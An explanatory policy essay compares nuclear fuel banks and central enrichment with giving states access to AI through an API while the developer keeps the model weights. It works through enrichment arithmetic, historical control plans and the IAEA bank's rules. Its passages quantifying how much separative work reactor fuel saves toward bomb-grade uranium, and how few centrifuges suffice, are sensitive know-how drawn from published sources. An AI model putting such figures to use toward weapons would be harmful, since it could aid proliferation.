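# Nuclear fuel banks and central enrichment as a model for giving states access to AI without the model weights

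## The bargain: fuel without enrichment, AI use without weights

Most nuclear power reactors run on enriched uranium, and a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also make material for bombs. Since 1946 governments have looked for ways to supply other states with reactor fuel without spreading enrichment plants. Some proposals would hand every enrichment plant to an international body. Others would leave the plants where they are and guarantee fuel to other states, for instance through a fuel bank, a reserve for states whose normal supplier has cut them off. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that civil nuclear material stays in peaceful use, keeps such a bank in Kazakhstan.

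Artificial intelligence now poses a similar problem. A trained AI model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. A health ministry that wants a powerful model to read scans or draft letters needs the model's answers much more than its weights.

In both fields, a supplier lets a state use a technology but keeps the means of producing it, and the state promises in return to forgo those means. This bargain has five parts.

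| Part | Uranium | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Useful product | Reactor fuel | The model's answers and the work it does |
| Dangerous means of production | Enrichment plants | The weights |
| Holder of those means | A state, a company or an international agency | Usually the company that trained the model |
| Rule for release | The conditions on which the holder delivers fuel | The conditions on which the holder answers requests |
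| Recipient's pledge | To do without enrichment | To do without the weights, and perhaps without a comparable model of its own |

The AI column is a sketch of terms that states could agree on. The uranium column has eighty years of proposals behind it.

### From ore to reactor fuel

Natural uranium is a mix of isotopes, atoms of the same element that differ slightly in mass. More than 99 percent of it is uranium-238 and about 0.7 percent is uranium-235, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Uranium Enrichment, Explained* (2025). Only uranium-235 can sustain the chain reaction that most reactors depend on, and natural uranium contains too little of it for them, so enrichment is used to raise its share.

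The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *The nuclear fuel cycle* describes how uranium ore becomes reactor fuel. A mill crushes the ore and extracts a concentrate called yellowcake. A conversion plant turns the yellowcake into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and an enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235 in the gas to between 3 and 5 percent. A fabrication plant then makes the enriched uranium into ceramic pellets, stacks the pellets in metal tubes and bundles the tubes into assemblies for the reactor. Operators replace about a third of the assemblies every 12 to 24 months, so a reactor with fresh fuel can usually run for a year or more before a missed delivery affects it.

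Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent uranium-235 is low-enriched uranium (LEU), and at 20 percent or more it is highly enriched uranium (HEU). Weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90 percent.

Most enrichment plants today use gas centrifuges, which the physicist John Holdren explains in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026). A rotor spins the gas at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more. The slightly heavier molecules, those with uranium-238, concentrate near the wall, which leaves the gas near the axis a little richer in uranium-235. Because the two isotopes differ so little in mass, each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so operators link hundreds or thousands of them in a cascade. Pipes carry the richer gas forward to the next centrifuge and the poorer gas back to the previous one.

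Two quantities measure the task. One is the natural uranium that goes in. If *x*<sub>p</sub> is the share of uranium-235 in the product, *x*<sub>f</sub> the share in the feed and *x*<sub>t</sub> the share left in the waste, then

feed ÷ product = (*x*<sub>p</sub> − *x*<sub>t</sub>) ÷ (*x*<sub>f</sub> − *x*<sub>t</sub>).

If the natural uranium feed contains 0.7 percent uranium-235 and the waste contains 0.3 percent, making a kilogram of fuel enriched to 5 percent takes 11.75 kilograms of natural uranium, and making a kilogram of bomb material enriched to 93 percent takes 232. Enrichment also takes work to separate the isotopes, which the industry measures and sells in separative work units (SWU). Holdren puts this work at 7.29 SWU for the kilogram of fuel and 202 SWU for the kilogram of bomb material.

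Bomb material is much harder to make per kilogram than reactor fuel, but a bomb needs only a few dozen kilograms, while a reactor consumes fuel by the tonne. On Holdren's figures, a large power reactor uses about 20,000 kilograms of 5 percent fuel a year. Enriching that fuel takes 146,000 SWU, or a year's work for some 2,900 modern centrifuges. A simple gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of uranium into another, takes about 10,000 SWU, and an implosion bomb takes about half that. The plant that feeds one reactor could therefore do the enrichment for about 15 gun-type bombs a year, or nearly 30 implosion bombs. More worryingly, some 200 of those centrifuges, far too few to fuel a power reactor, could do the enrichment for one gun-type bomb in a year.

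The same centrifuges and operating skills can be used to enrich uranium for reactors or for weapons. *Uranium Enrichment*, a guide from the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, states that uranium for weapons would have to come from plants specially designed to produce at least 90 percent uranium-235. A cascade laid out for 5 percent can't simply be switched to 90 percent, but a government with the centrifuges and the skills to run them can rearrange the machines or build a second, smaller hall. Inspectors visit the enrichment plant at Almelo in the Netherlands, which is licensed for no more than 6 percent, because its technology can also make weapons-grade uranium, according to the IAEA's *Inspecting the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2018).

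Some reactors run on unenriched, or natural, uranium. The Canadian CANDU design can do this because it uses heavy water, which absorbs few neutrons. A state with only such reactors has no use for an enrichment bargain. Its spent fuel still contains plutonium, as does that of other uranium reactors, and a reprocessing plant can extract the plutonium for weapons.

### Weights, and two ways to use a model

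A developer trains an AI model by passing huge amounts of text and other data through it on thousands of specialised chips, gradually adjusting its weights to improve its outputs. The final weights are saved as a file. To run the model, a computer loads the file, converts the user's request into numbers and uses the weights to calculate a reply, usually one fragment of a word at a time. Running a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, still takes powerful hardware, but only a small fraction of the amount used to train it.

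Someone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights are available to anyone, runs it on their own machines. The developer does not see their requests and can neither refuse them nor take back the weights. The user can also train the model further, whether to teach it a local language or to remove its refusals to help with weapons.

An API lets a user send requests to a model that runs on the provider's computers. The provider can read or filter the requests, charge for them, and close the user's account. This is a form of structured access, in which people use a model under rules and technical limits while its holder keeps the weights.

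There are many options between these two. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) describes a scale that runs from models known only to a few developers to models that anyone can download in full, with gated access, hosted access and partial downloads in between. The paper also warns against taking a holder's stated policy at face value, and gives two examples. Meta released the weights of its language model LLaMA only to researchers and others it approved individually, but a week later the weights had leaked onto a public file-sharing network. Google researchers published a technique for cloning styles in AI-generated art but withheld the code for fear of misuse. One person reproduced the technique in 11 days on Stable Diffusion, an openly released image model, and published the result.

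Writing on AI policy often draws comparisons with nuclear controls, but proposals differ on what to control. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, borrows from nuclear institutions and would control chips by barring states without certified regulation of frontier AI from importing advanced ones. He finds the analogy apt because training a frontier model requires huge, visible and expensive facilities, and few firms supply them. He notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control. He grants that much more efficient training methods would weaken the case.

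Comparing the weights to the enrichment plant is a separate analogy, which does not come from him. The most important similarity here is that each lets its owner make both the useful product and the dangerous one without anyone's permission. The analogy is looser in other respects. A centrifuge plant takes years and rare skills to build, whereas a thief can copy a file of weights and the owner may never notice. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no AI company yet met the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. That is roughly the level needed to stop criminal gangs or disloyal insiders.

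Fuel also leaves a state less dependent on its supplier than API access does. Fuel rods in the state's own reactor keep working after a dispute with the supplier, whereas an AI provider can cut off API access at any time. A state that uses a foreign model this way is like a country that imports electricity rather than fuel.

### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

The US government published the first official version of the bargain in March 1946, seven months after the bombing of Hiroshima. Dean Acheson, then Under Secretary of State, chaired a committee on the control of atomic energy, which appointed five consultants led by David Lilienthal, the head of a federal power agency. In just over seven weeks, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, now usually called *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. The government presented it as a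 basis for discussion, not as policy.

The consultants first rejected the obvious plan, a treaty banning atomic weapons with inspectors to enforce it. If states may run uranium mines and enrichment plants for peaceful purposes, inspectors have to work out whether a lawful plant is being used unlawfully, which is very hard. Banning states from running any such facility would remove that problem, because finding one would be enough to show a violation. This is still the best argument for asking a recipient to give up enrichment altogether. It applies only partly to AI, because a training run needs a conspicuous data centre, but a copied file of weights can be kept without one.

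They also did not want an international body to own everything, since states would find such a complete monopoly hard to live under. So they classed an activity as dangerous only if it solved one of the main problems of making a bomb, either as it stood or after "subtle alterations". Those problems were getting the raw material, producing uranium-235 or plutonium in sufficient quality and quantity, and turning these into a weapon. By this test, uranium mining, enrichment "by any methods now known to us", plutonium production and research on atomic explosives were all dangerous. Barnard and colleagues classed radioactive tracers for medicine and science as safe, along with small research reactors and, with some hesitation, power reactors that ran on "denatured" fuel.

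Denatured fuel was uranium-235 or plutonium mixed with something that made it unsuitable for bombs but still usable in reactors. The consultants thought a state that diverted this fuel from one power reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons from it, but they admitted that new methods might shorten that time. Bernard Baruch presented a revised version of their plan to the United Nations that June. In that speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he remarked that the public seemed to have overestimated denaturing as a safety measure.

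An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own and run the mines and the enrichment plants. States would build their own safe reactors under licence, after the Authority had reviewed the designs, and would lease the fuel. Because the Authority would still own the fuel, its staff could visit the sites where states used it, partly as fellow researchers and partly as inspectors.

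This scheme has all five parts of the bargain, but its holder is unusual. In most later versions, some states or companies keep their plants and others have none. Here no state would have its own plants in the end, including the United States, though the consultants left open how long the United States could go on making bombs in the meantime.

The danger would have remained under the Authority. The consultants estimated that for every kilowatt generated in safe reactors, about one more would have to be generated in dangerous reactors at the plants that made the fuel. Those plants would also have to be on some state's territory, and the consultants wanted them distributed among countries so that none gained an advantage from its share. Baruch estimated that a government that seized one might have a bomb within 12 months.

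The consultants wrote that their line "will not stay fixed", and they wanted the Authority to do its own research, even on explosives, so that it would be the first to know when the line had to move. AI regulators have met the same difficulty. Several governments use the amount of computing that went into training a model as a rough measure of its danger, and Belfield reports that they intend to raise the threshold over time.

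Baruch kept the Authority and the leased fuel but added fixed penalties for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto (U.S. Department of Energy, *Negotiating International Control*). The UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved a report on these lines on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Australian Delegation, United Nations, 1946). The Soviet veto in the Security Council was enough to stop it. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on atomic weapons first and had been building its own bomb since August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* records that the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned the plan as a device for preserving the American monopoly.

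Anyone who proposes such a bargain again, for uranium or for AI, has to answer whether the holder can supply the product without also supplying the danger, and whether states will accept the terms.

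## How far reactor fuel is from weapon material

The nuclear bargain is based on the assumption that a state with reactor fuel but no enrichment plant cannot make a bomb. But producing the fuel already takes most of the separative work needed for bomb material. A kilogram of bomb material takes about 21 kilograms of fuel to make, and by Holdren's figures it takes about 28 times the separative work of a kilogram of fuel.

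### The separative work formula

An enrichment plant splits a mass *F* of feed into a mass *P* of product and a mass *T* of waste, which the industry calls tails. The separative work is

SWU = *P* · V(*x*<sub>p</sub>) + *T* · V(*x*<sub>t</sub>) − *F* · V(*x*<sub>f</sub>),

where *x*<sub>p</sub>, *x*<sub>t</sub> and *x*<sub>f</sub> are again the shares of uranium-235 in the product, the tails and the feed. V is the value function, which the physicist Paul Dirac derived and which Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, give as

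V(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln(*x* ÷ (1 − *x*)).

The fraction *x* ÷ (1 − *x*) is the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238. Its logarithm is negative when uranium-235 makes up less than half of the mix and positive when it makes up more. The factor 2*x* − 1 changes sign at the same point, so V is never negative. It is zero for an even mix and rises as the uranium gets closer to being purely one isotope. V therefore measures how well separated the isotopes are in a kilogram of uranium, and the formula subtracts the total separation in what entered the plant from the total in everything that leaves. The result is in units of mass, not energy, so course notes from MIT also call an SWU a kilogram of separative work.

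Take one kilogram of product at 90 percent, made from natural uranium at 0.711 percent with tails at 0.3 percent. By the feed formula given earlier, the plant needs 218.2 kilograms of natural uranium and leaves 217.2 kilograms of tails. The values are 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed, so

1 × 1.758 + 217.2 × 5.771 − 218.2 × 4.869 ≈ 193 SWU.

The product contributes less than 2 SWU to that sum. Nearly all the work goes into sorting a large mass of uranium that ends up as waste.

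If the operator stops at 4.95 percent, near the top of the range for ordinary reactor fuel, each kilogram has taken 7.10 SWU. Making one kilogram at 90 percent from this fuel takes 21.1 kilograms of it and another 43 SWU, if the waste from this second step comes out at 0.711 percent and goes back to the start as feed. Producing the 21.1 kilograms of fuel therefore took 150 of the 193 SWU, or 78 percent. If the operator instead stripped the second step's waste down to 0.3 percent, the fuel needed would fall to 19.3 kilograms, and the share of the work already done to 71 percent.

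Making reactor fuel takes so much of the enrichment work needed for bomb material because the early steps remove most of the uranium-238. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235, and reactor fuel has about 19. The later steps raise the percentage of uranium-235 much further but handle far less material. The table follows the same kilogram of bomb material through four levels of enrichment.

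| Share of uranium-235 | Uranium-238 atoms per uranium-235 atom | Uranium needed at this level | SWU already spent | SWU still to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 140 | 218 kg | 0 | 193 |
| 4.95% (reactor fuel) | 19 | 21 kg | 150 | 43 |
| 19.75% (just under the limit for LEU) | 4 | 4.7 kg | 177 | 16 |
| 90% (weapons) | 0.1 | 1 kg | 193 | 0 |

*Another Dirac* (2010) compares the same three starting points: natural uranium, reactor fuel and the upper limit of LEU. It likens uranium-235 atoms to needles that become easier to find as the haystack shrinks.

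The third row matters because some newer reactor designs use uranium enriched to just under 20 percent, known as high-assay low-enriched uranium. It is legally LEU, but 92 percent of the enrichment work needed to reach weapon grade is already done. Experts also dispute whether it needs any further enrichment to be used in a weapon. The nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp and colleagues argued that a state could conceivably make a bomb from it directly, and that the civilian limit should therefore fall to 10 or 12 percent. Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, find this unconvincing and think a lower limit would do real harm to civil nuclear technology. If Kemp and colleagues are right, a fuel guarantee for these reactors would supply weapon material. Ordinary fuel doesn't raise this problem, because no quantity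 of uranium at 4.95 percent can produce a nuclear explosion.

### What delivered fuel is worth to a state with centrifuges

Starting from reactor fuel saves a state with centrifuges most of the enrichment work, but a state without them can't do even the last 43 SWU. A simple gun-type bomb needs about 50 kilograms of uranium at 90 percent, which would take roughly 9,600 SWU from natural uranium but only about 2,200 from reactor fuel. Holdren estimated that 200 modern centrifuges could do the job in a year from natural uranium. Starting from reactor fuel, they would need less than three months and about a tonne of fuel, a twentieth of what one large reactor uses annually.

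Wood and colleagues analyzed a similar case with much cruder centrifuges, the Pakistani P-1 type that Iran had copied. Their larger plant had 36 cascades of 164 centrifuges each. Starting from natural uranium, it could make about 40 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year if its operators fed the product back through the same cascades. Rebuilding the pipework of 12 cascades would raise that to more than 90 kilograms, after a delay of weeks or months. With a stock of uranium enriched to 3.5 percent, 12 cascades could make 90 kilograms a year, and all 36 could make three times as much.

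A cascade built for reactor fuel could begin turning its own product into highly enriched uranium within days. A centrifuge holds only a few grams of gas, so operators can flush it in less than an hour, and even early machines need only 30 to 40 stages to reach weapon-grade levels. IAEA safeguards work by detecting misuse early enough for other governments to react, and such a fast switch may not leave them enough time.

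Wood and colleagues therefore recommend storing enriched uranium away from the enrichment plant, and as oxide rather than the hexafluoride gas that centrifuges use. Finished reactor fuel already consists of oxide pellets, so a state that diverted it would have to cut open the assemblies and convert the uranium back into gas. These steps take time and give inspectors more chances to notice the diversion. But the precaution helps only against small plants, because a large plant can make bomb material quickly even from natural uranium.

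The recipient's pledge therefore matters more than the size of the stock. A tonne of ordinary fuel poses little risk in a state without centrifuges, but it would save a state with a few hundred centrifuges more than three quarters of the work for its first bomb. The corresponding question for AI is how much of a model's ability a user can recover from its answers.

### Plutonium in spent fuel

A state that pledges not to enrich uranium could still use plutonium for a bomb. In a running reactor, some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and decays in two steps into plutonium-239. Spent fuel from an ordinary power reactor is about 1 percent plutonium, so a large reactor that discharges 20 tonnes of fuel a year produces about 200 kilograms of it. The IAEA plans its inspections on the assumption that 8 kilograms could be enough for a bomb.

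Plutonium is a different element from uranium, so a reprocessing plant can separate the two chemically, without centrifuges. This is still difficult because spent fuel is so radioactive that workers must handle it remotely, behind thick shielding. Fuel that has spent years in a reactor also contains plutonium isotopes that complicate bomb design, although a state can reduce that problem by removing the fuel early.

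*The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program* rates making plutonium in a reactor as the cheapest and fastest way for a small or developing country to get weapon material, if it faces no technical or political obstacles. North Korea took this route first. The political scientist Montgomery notes in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that its 2006 test used plutonium, even though it had also acquired centrifuge technology.

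A fuel bank does not address this plutonium, because it only replaces fresh fuel that has failed to arrive. To remove the plutonium, the supplier has to take back the spent fuel. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan allowed for this by leasing the fuel. In 2005, Russia agreed with Iran to take back spent fuel from the reactor at Bushehr, which runs on Russian fuel.

Take-back appeals to the recipient because it also removes a waste problem that lasts for millennia. The supplier has to accept another country's radioactive waste, which is usually unpopular at home. Even a willing supplier can't collect the fuel at once, because it has to cool for years in a pool beside the reactor before it can travel. Several years' worth of plutonium therefore stays in the recipient's territory, so take-back isn't much use without a pledge not to reprocess and inspectors at the pool.

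### Undeclared enrichment plants

The other gap is a centrifuge plant that inspectors don't know about. The older method of enrichment, gaseous diffusion, used huge compressors to push uranium gas through porous barriers. Wood and colleagues put its power use at 10,000 watts per square metre of floor. A centrifuge plant uses about 160, roughly as much as a food-service business. Most of its pipes run below atmospheric pressure, so very little gas leaks out, and what does escape can't be detected more than a few kilometres away. Wood and colleagues estimate that a plant that could turn reactor fuel into bomb material would fit in a building of 500 square metres.

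Wood and colleagues conclude that infrared cameras could not pick out such a building. Montgomery is more optimistic, writing that a heat signature allowed the probable discovery of a covert North Korean enrichment site at Kangson. One probable discovery is weak evidence that inspectors would find the next plant, but it suggests that detection is not impossible.

A hidden enrichment plant still needs uranium, so Wood and colleagues propose that inspectors track natural uranium hexafluoride from the conversion plants that make it, a stage that has traditionally received little attention. The bargain also helps because, as the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants reasoned, any enrichment plant is a violation in a state that has given up enrichment, though inspectors still have to find it.

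### Kemp's argument that states can build centrifuges alone

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly all states can now build the basic gas centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign assistance or materials that export controls could stop. He argues that suppliers therefore can no longer enforce the bargain by withholding help.

His evidence is mainly historical. He told MIT News, in *3 Questions*, that he had studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He also drew on previously secret American and British government studies. He concluded that technology had once been a real barrier, but that this barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s as ordinary engineering caught up with an unchanged design.

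According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), Kemp found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, gives a slightly different count in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, a largely favourable response. He writes that 13 of the 20 states that built enrichment facilities had no outside help. Kemp counts Italy and Sweden among the independent cases, and neither built a bomb. Brazil also claims its own centrifuge design, with two magnetic bearings where others have one. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil as Litmus Test* describes tense talks with the IAEA over Brazil's wish to hide the machines from inspectors behind shrouds.

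Enriching uranium for a bomb takes far fewer people and a much smaller plant than it did at the time of the Acheson-Lilienthal report. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan 2025) quotes Kemp on the wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, which employed 12,000 people at its peak and covered 44 acres under one roof. By the 1960s, he writes, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant to enrich uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator, and in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million.

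Kemp would keep export controls. He thinks they still hold back high-performance centrifuges and other routes to a bomb, and that they can make things harder for governments that run research programmes badly. He names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as states that failed for that reason. But he wants policy to concentrate on why states seek weapons, whether for security or status.

Other scholars give suppliers a much larger role. Before Kemp's article appeared, Matthew Kroenig and David Albright discussed their books on nuclear assistance and smuggling at a Carnegie event. According to Carnegie's summary (2010), countries seeking nuclear weapons rarely develop programmes alone and usually have help from other states, firms or illicit networks.

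In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, Gheorghe (2019) offers a theory of why that help varies over time. When many suppliers compete, buyers can play them off against each other and get sensitive technology on easy terms. When the great powers cooperate to restrain suppliers, fewer states succeed. She counts seven states that acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, two between 1975 and 1990, and one between 1991 and 2014, a period in which South Africa also gave up its weapons. She also points out that every state that got the bomb combined several routes to it. Even the Soviet Union used captured German facilities, spies and Swedish centrifuge technology alongside its own work.

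This is weaker evidence against Kemp than it looks. States that bought help may have done so because it was available, and might have managed without it. Tighter supply, as Gheorghe argues, could explain the decline in new nuclear states, but the same decline could occur if more states were able to build the bomb and fewer wanted to. Worryingly, her theory also predicts that as power spreads among more rivals, they will find it harder to restrain suppliers.

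Montgomery replies more directly that working centrifuges depend on tacit knowledge, which engineers gain through practice and can't put into a blueprint, and on organisations able to absorb it. His main case is the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, who stole designs from the European enrichment company Urenco and later sold centrifuge technology to Iran and Libya. The stolen plans were incomplete, and the design was hard to build because its rotor had several sections joined by flexible bellows. Montgomery cites Kemp's own estimate that Pakistan needed six years to get its version working, compared with an average of two years for simpler home-grown machines. Shared parts also made the network's customers easier to track, which helped American and British intelligence expose the network. Montgomery counts the episode as a success for nonproliferation.

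Much of that evidence concerns borrowed designs, and the comparison of six years with two supports Kemp, since a state that ignored the black market and built something simple would have done better. Montgomery's point about organisations is harder to answer, because a home-grown programme also needs competent managers and a working industrial base. Kemp accepts this for Libya and possibly Iraq but expects such weaknesses to stop only a small subset of future attempts. In effect, the two disagree about how many of the states that might want a bomb resemble Libya rather than Sweden. On present evidence Kemp seems right about industrialised states, which are also the most likely to run power reactors and need fuel.

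Most of those states have held back anyway. Jenkins gives much of the credit to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. He counts only nine members known or suspected to have carried out secret nuclear activities after joining, and all but Iraq and Syria chose or agreed to stop well short of a weapon. Kemp points to the value states place on good relations with countries that oppose the spread of nuclear weapons. A fuel guarantee can remove the fear of running out of fuel as a reason to build an enrichment plant, but it doesn't address a government's desire for security or prestige.

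## How the IAEA fuel bank works and what it has done

The IAEA began as a plan for a fuel bank. In a speech to the United Nations on 8 December 1953, now known as "Atoms for Peace", US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that states give part of their uranium and other fissionable material to a new international agency. The agency would guard this material and share it out for medicine, farming and above all electricity in "the power-starved areas of the world" (quoted in Rauf 2015). Eisenhower asked much less of the nuclear powers than the Acheson-Lilienthal report had, because they would keep their mines, enrichment plants and bombs and contribute only some of their material.

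The IAEA's Statute of 1956 allowed for such a pool. *Security of Fuel Supply* (Alldred, 2012), a set of slides by the manager of the fuel bank project, cites two of its clauses. Article III.B.2 gives the IAEA control over the use of fissionable material it has received, to keep that use peaceful. Article XII.A.5 lets it require states to deposit surplus material, such as plutonium recovered from spent fuel, to prevent stockpiling.

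The pool never formed because the suppliers preferred to deal with their customers directly. The United States signed its first bilateral agreements on civil nuclear cooperation in 1955, two years before the IAEA opened. By supplying uranium itself, it could choose its customers, set its own conditions and help American companies sell reactors. Giving the uranium to the IAEA would have meant sharing those decisions with other governments. PNNL, an American government laboratory, noted that some also doubted whether the agency should own nuclear material, since it would then have to safeguard itself. The IAEA mostly ended up inspecting material that belonged to others. A committee on assurances of supply met there from 1980 to 1987 but did not set up a working scheme.

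### From the 2006 offer to the first delivery

Interest revived in 2003, when the IAEA's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, called for a way to assure fuel supplies and limit the number of new enrichment and reprocessing plants. About a dozen proposals followed. The present bank grew out of a September 2006 offer by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a private American organisation, of $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett. According to *IAEA launches fuel bank for low-enriched uranium* (Guinnessy, 2017), Buffett agreed to this when NTI's co-chairman, Sam Nunn, phoned him from outside the IAEA's headquarters during a break in negotiations.

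NTI gave the IAEA two years to approve the reserve and required the agency's member states to add $100 million in cash or uranium, according to a speech by Holgate, an NTI vice president, in *New Framework for the Utilization of Nuclear Energy in the 21st Century*. NTI extended the deadline three times, as Horner reports in *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan*. The United States contributed about half of the member states' share, the European Union $32 million, Norway $5 million, and Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates $10 million each. On 3 December 2010 the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors approved the bank by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions.

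Holgate had argued that the reserve would almost certainly have to be outside the six main supplier countries to back up their contracts. Kazakhstan, the only country to show interest by the time of the vote, offered a site at its Ulba Metallurgical Plant, which had handled uranium for decades. The two sides took nearly three and a half years to negotiate a host agreement, a delay that Rauf blames on their inexperience and the IAEA's demands. They signed the ten-year agreement in August 2015. The IAEA owns the uranium and leases the storage building for one euro a year, while Kazakhstan is responsible for safety and security.

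The IAEA also needed uranium that it could release freely. Governments that export uranium often keep a right, known in the trade as a flag, to approve any later transfer. Flagged uranium would be of little use against a political cut-off, because the government behind the cut-off might also be able to veto the release. Some supplier states still wanted the IAEA to respect these rights. Rauf writes that the IAEA secretariat objected and said it would buy only uranium free of conditions that conflicted with the bank's purpose.

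The first 32 cylinders arrived on 17 October 2019 and the remaining 28 on 10 December, according to the IAEA's overview of the bank. Orano, a French company, supplied the first batch, and Kazatomprom, Kazakhstan's state uranium company, supplied the second, more than 13 years after NTI's offer.

### How a state would draw on the bank

Suppose a country with one large reactor buys its enriched uranium from a single foreign company, and that company's government blocks the next delivery. Under the IAEA's current rules, the country can turn to the bank only if "exceptional circumstances" have disrupted its supply and it has failed to get uranium on the market, from another government or by any other means. The test in Alldred's slides is narrower and excludes disruptions with technical or commercial causes. A blocked export licence would count as a disruption under either wording. A price dispute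 would fail the narrower test, and under the current one the country would probably have to show that nobody else would sell to it.

The state must also have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all its nuclear material. The IAEA's latest annual safeguards report must have found no diversion of declared material in that state, and the Board must not be considering any safeguards problem there. Carnegie Endowment (2009) pointed out that an earlier draft of the rules required safeguards only on the delivered uranium, so it would have let in nuclear-weapon states and states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The final rules exclude India, Israel and Pakistan, whose agreements cover only particular sites and materials.

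The rules do not require an additional protocol, a further agreement that gives inspectors wider access to look for undeclared activities. Holgate had thought the IAEA might ask for one. The omission matters because a hidden centrifuge plant is the main way to cheat on a fuel bargain, and inspectors can find that a state has not diverted its *declared* material without learning much about whether it has such a plant. Harvey defends the omission in *From Theory to Reality*, arguing that the bank exists to persuade states that they can rely on the fuel market and that every extra condition reduces the number of states it can persuade.

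The Director General decides whether a request meets the criteria, which the Board approved in advance. The Board receives reports but does not vote on each release. Yudin (2011), in *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, explains that a Russian reserve has the same rule because the Board may include the states that cut off the supply, and they might try to block the replacement.

The Board still has some influence, because a safeguards problem on its agenda makes a state ineligible. Harvey argues that a majority of the Board could dismiss a spurious accusation. But a serious question can stay open for years, and the state can't draw on the bank until it has satisfied the inspectors. States under suspicion are also among the most likely to have their fuel supply cut off, and they can cite that risk as a reason to enrich uranium themselves.

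If the Director General agrees, the state signs a supply agreement and pays in full before the uranium leaves. The price is the full cost of refilling the bank. Holgate had suggested charging the price in the state's broken contract, so that no government could stage a dispute to get cheaper uranium. The IAEA's rule protects the stock better, but a state has to pay whatever uranium costs during a crisis. Yudin puts the early 2011 value of 120 tonnes of hexafluoride in the Russian reserve at $300 million. At that price, a year's fuel for one large reactor, about 20 tonnes of uranium, would have cost about $75 million before being made into fuel rods.

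The state may use the uranium only to make fuel for the power plant whose supply failed. It needs the IAEA's consent to enrich the uranium further, transfer it or reprocess the spent fuel, and the restrictions also cover any plutonium that forms in the fuel. The IAEA can report a breach to the UN Security Council. These limits are needed because a state with centrifuges could further enrich a 30-tonne reload of 4.95 percent enriched uranium to make nearly 30 gun-type bombs.

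These promises cover only the delivered uranium, and the bank does not require a state to give up enrichment altogether. NTI had meant the reserve for countries that had chosen to rely on foreign suppliers and so had no enrichment plants. Some early fuel bank proposals made renouncing enrichment a condition, according to the Arms Control Association's *Kazakhstan Approved as Fuel Bank Site* (2015), but developing countries objected. The document that went to the Board in November 2010, which Horner quotes, states that a right to the bank's uranium "shall not require giving up the right" to a national fuel cycle. Even a state that already runs an enrichment plant can apply. The IAEA therefore accurately describes the bank as consistent with its members' rights. Without this requirement, however, the bank lacks one of the five parts of the original bargain, the recipient's pledge.

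Once the state has paid, the Ulba plant prepares the cylinders and sends them by train. The state takes ownership at the plant gate, so it is liable for them during the journey. It then needs a fabricator to make the hexafluoride into assemblies that fit its reactor. The IAEA doesn't stock finished assemblies because reactor designs differ and it can't know which state will need fuel. If the state's usual uranium supplier also made its assemblies, a cut-off could stop both, and the bank can replace only the uranium. Holgate suggested licensing alternative fabricators in advance. A Japanese proposal from 2006 would have had the IAEA match states facing supply problems with spare capacity at every stage from uranium ore to fuel fabrication.

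A missed delivery usually takes a long time to affect a reactor, so the country in this example would probably have time to complete the paperwork and get the uranium by train. The first delivery to the bank took a little over four weeks to arrive from France. Finding a fuel fabricator could take much longer.

### How much 90 tonnes is

The bank holds 60 cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, but IAEA publications give different accounts of the amount. The overview gives 90 tonnes of hexafluoride, while Jawerth's *Fully Stocked and Operational* gives 90 tonnes of LEU. Fluorine makes up about a third of the compound's weight, so 90 tonnes of hexafluoride would contain only 61 tonnes of uranium.

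The 90 tonnes is probably the weight of the uranium alone, not of the uranium hexafluoride. The 60 cylinders are standard 30B cylinders, each of which can hold about 2.28 tonnes of hexafluoride, containing 1.54 tonnes of uranium. The IAEA describes the cylinders as full, which would mean they hold 92 tonnes of uranium. If they held only 90 tonnes of hexafluoride, they would be about two-thirds full.

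According to Jawerth, the stock is enough for one full core of a 1,000-megawatt reactor or three reloads, so a country could use it to start a new reactor or to keep an existing one running for about three years. The enrichment level varies within the stock. Rauf describes a plan for 51 to 58 tonnes at 4.95 percent, 26 to 37 tonnes at 3.2 percent and a few tonnes at 1.6 percent, a mix meant to suit as many reactor types as possible.

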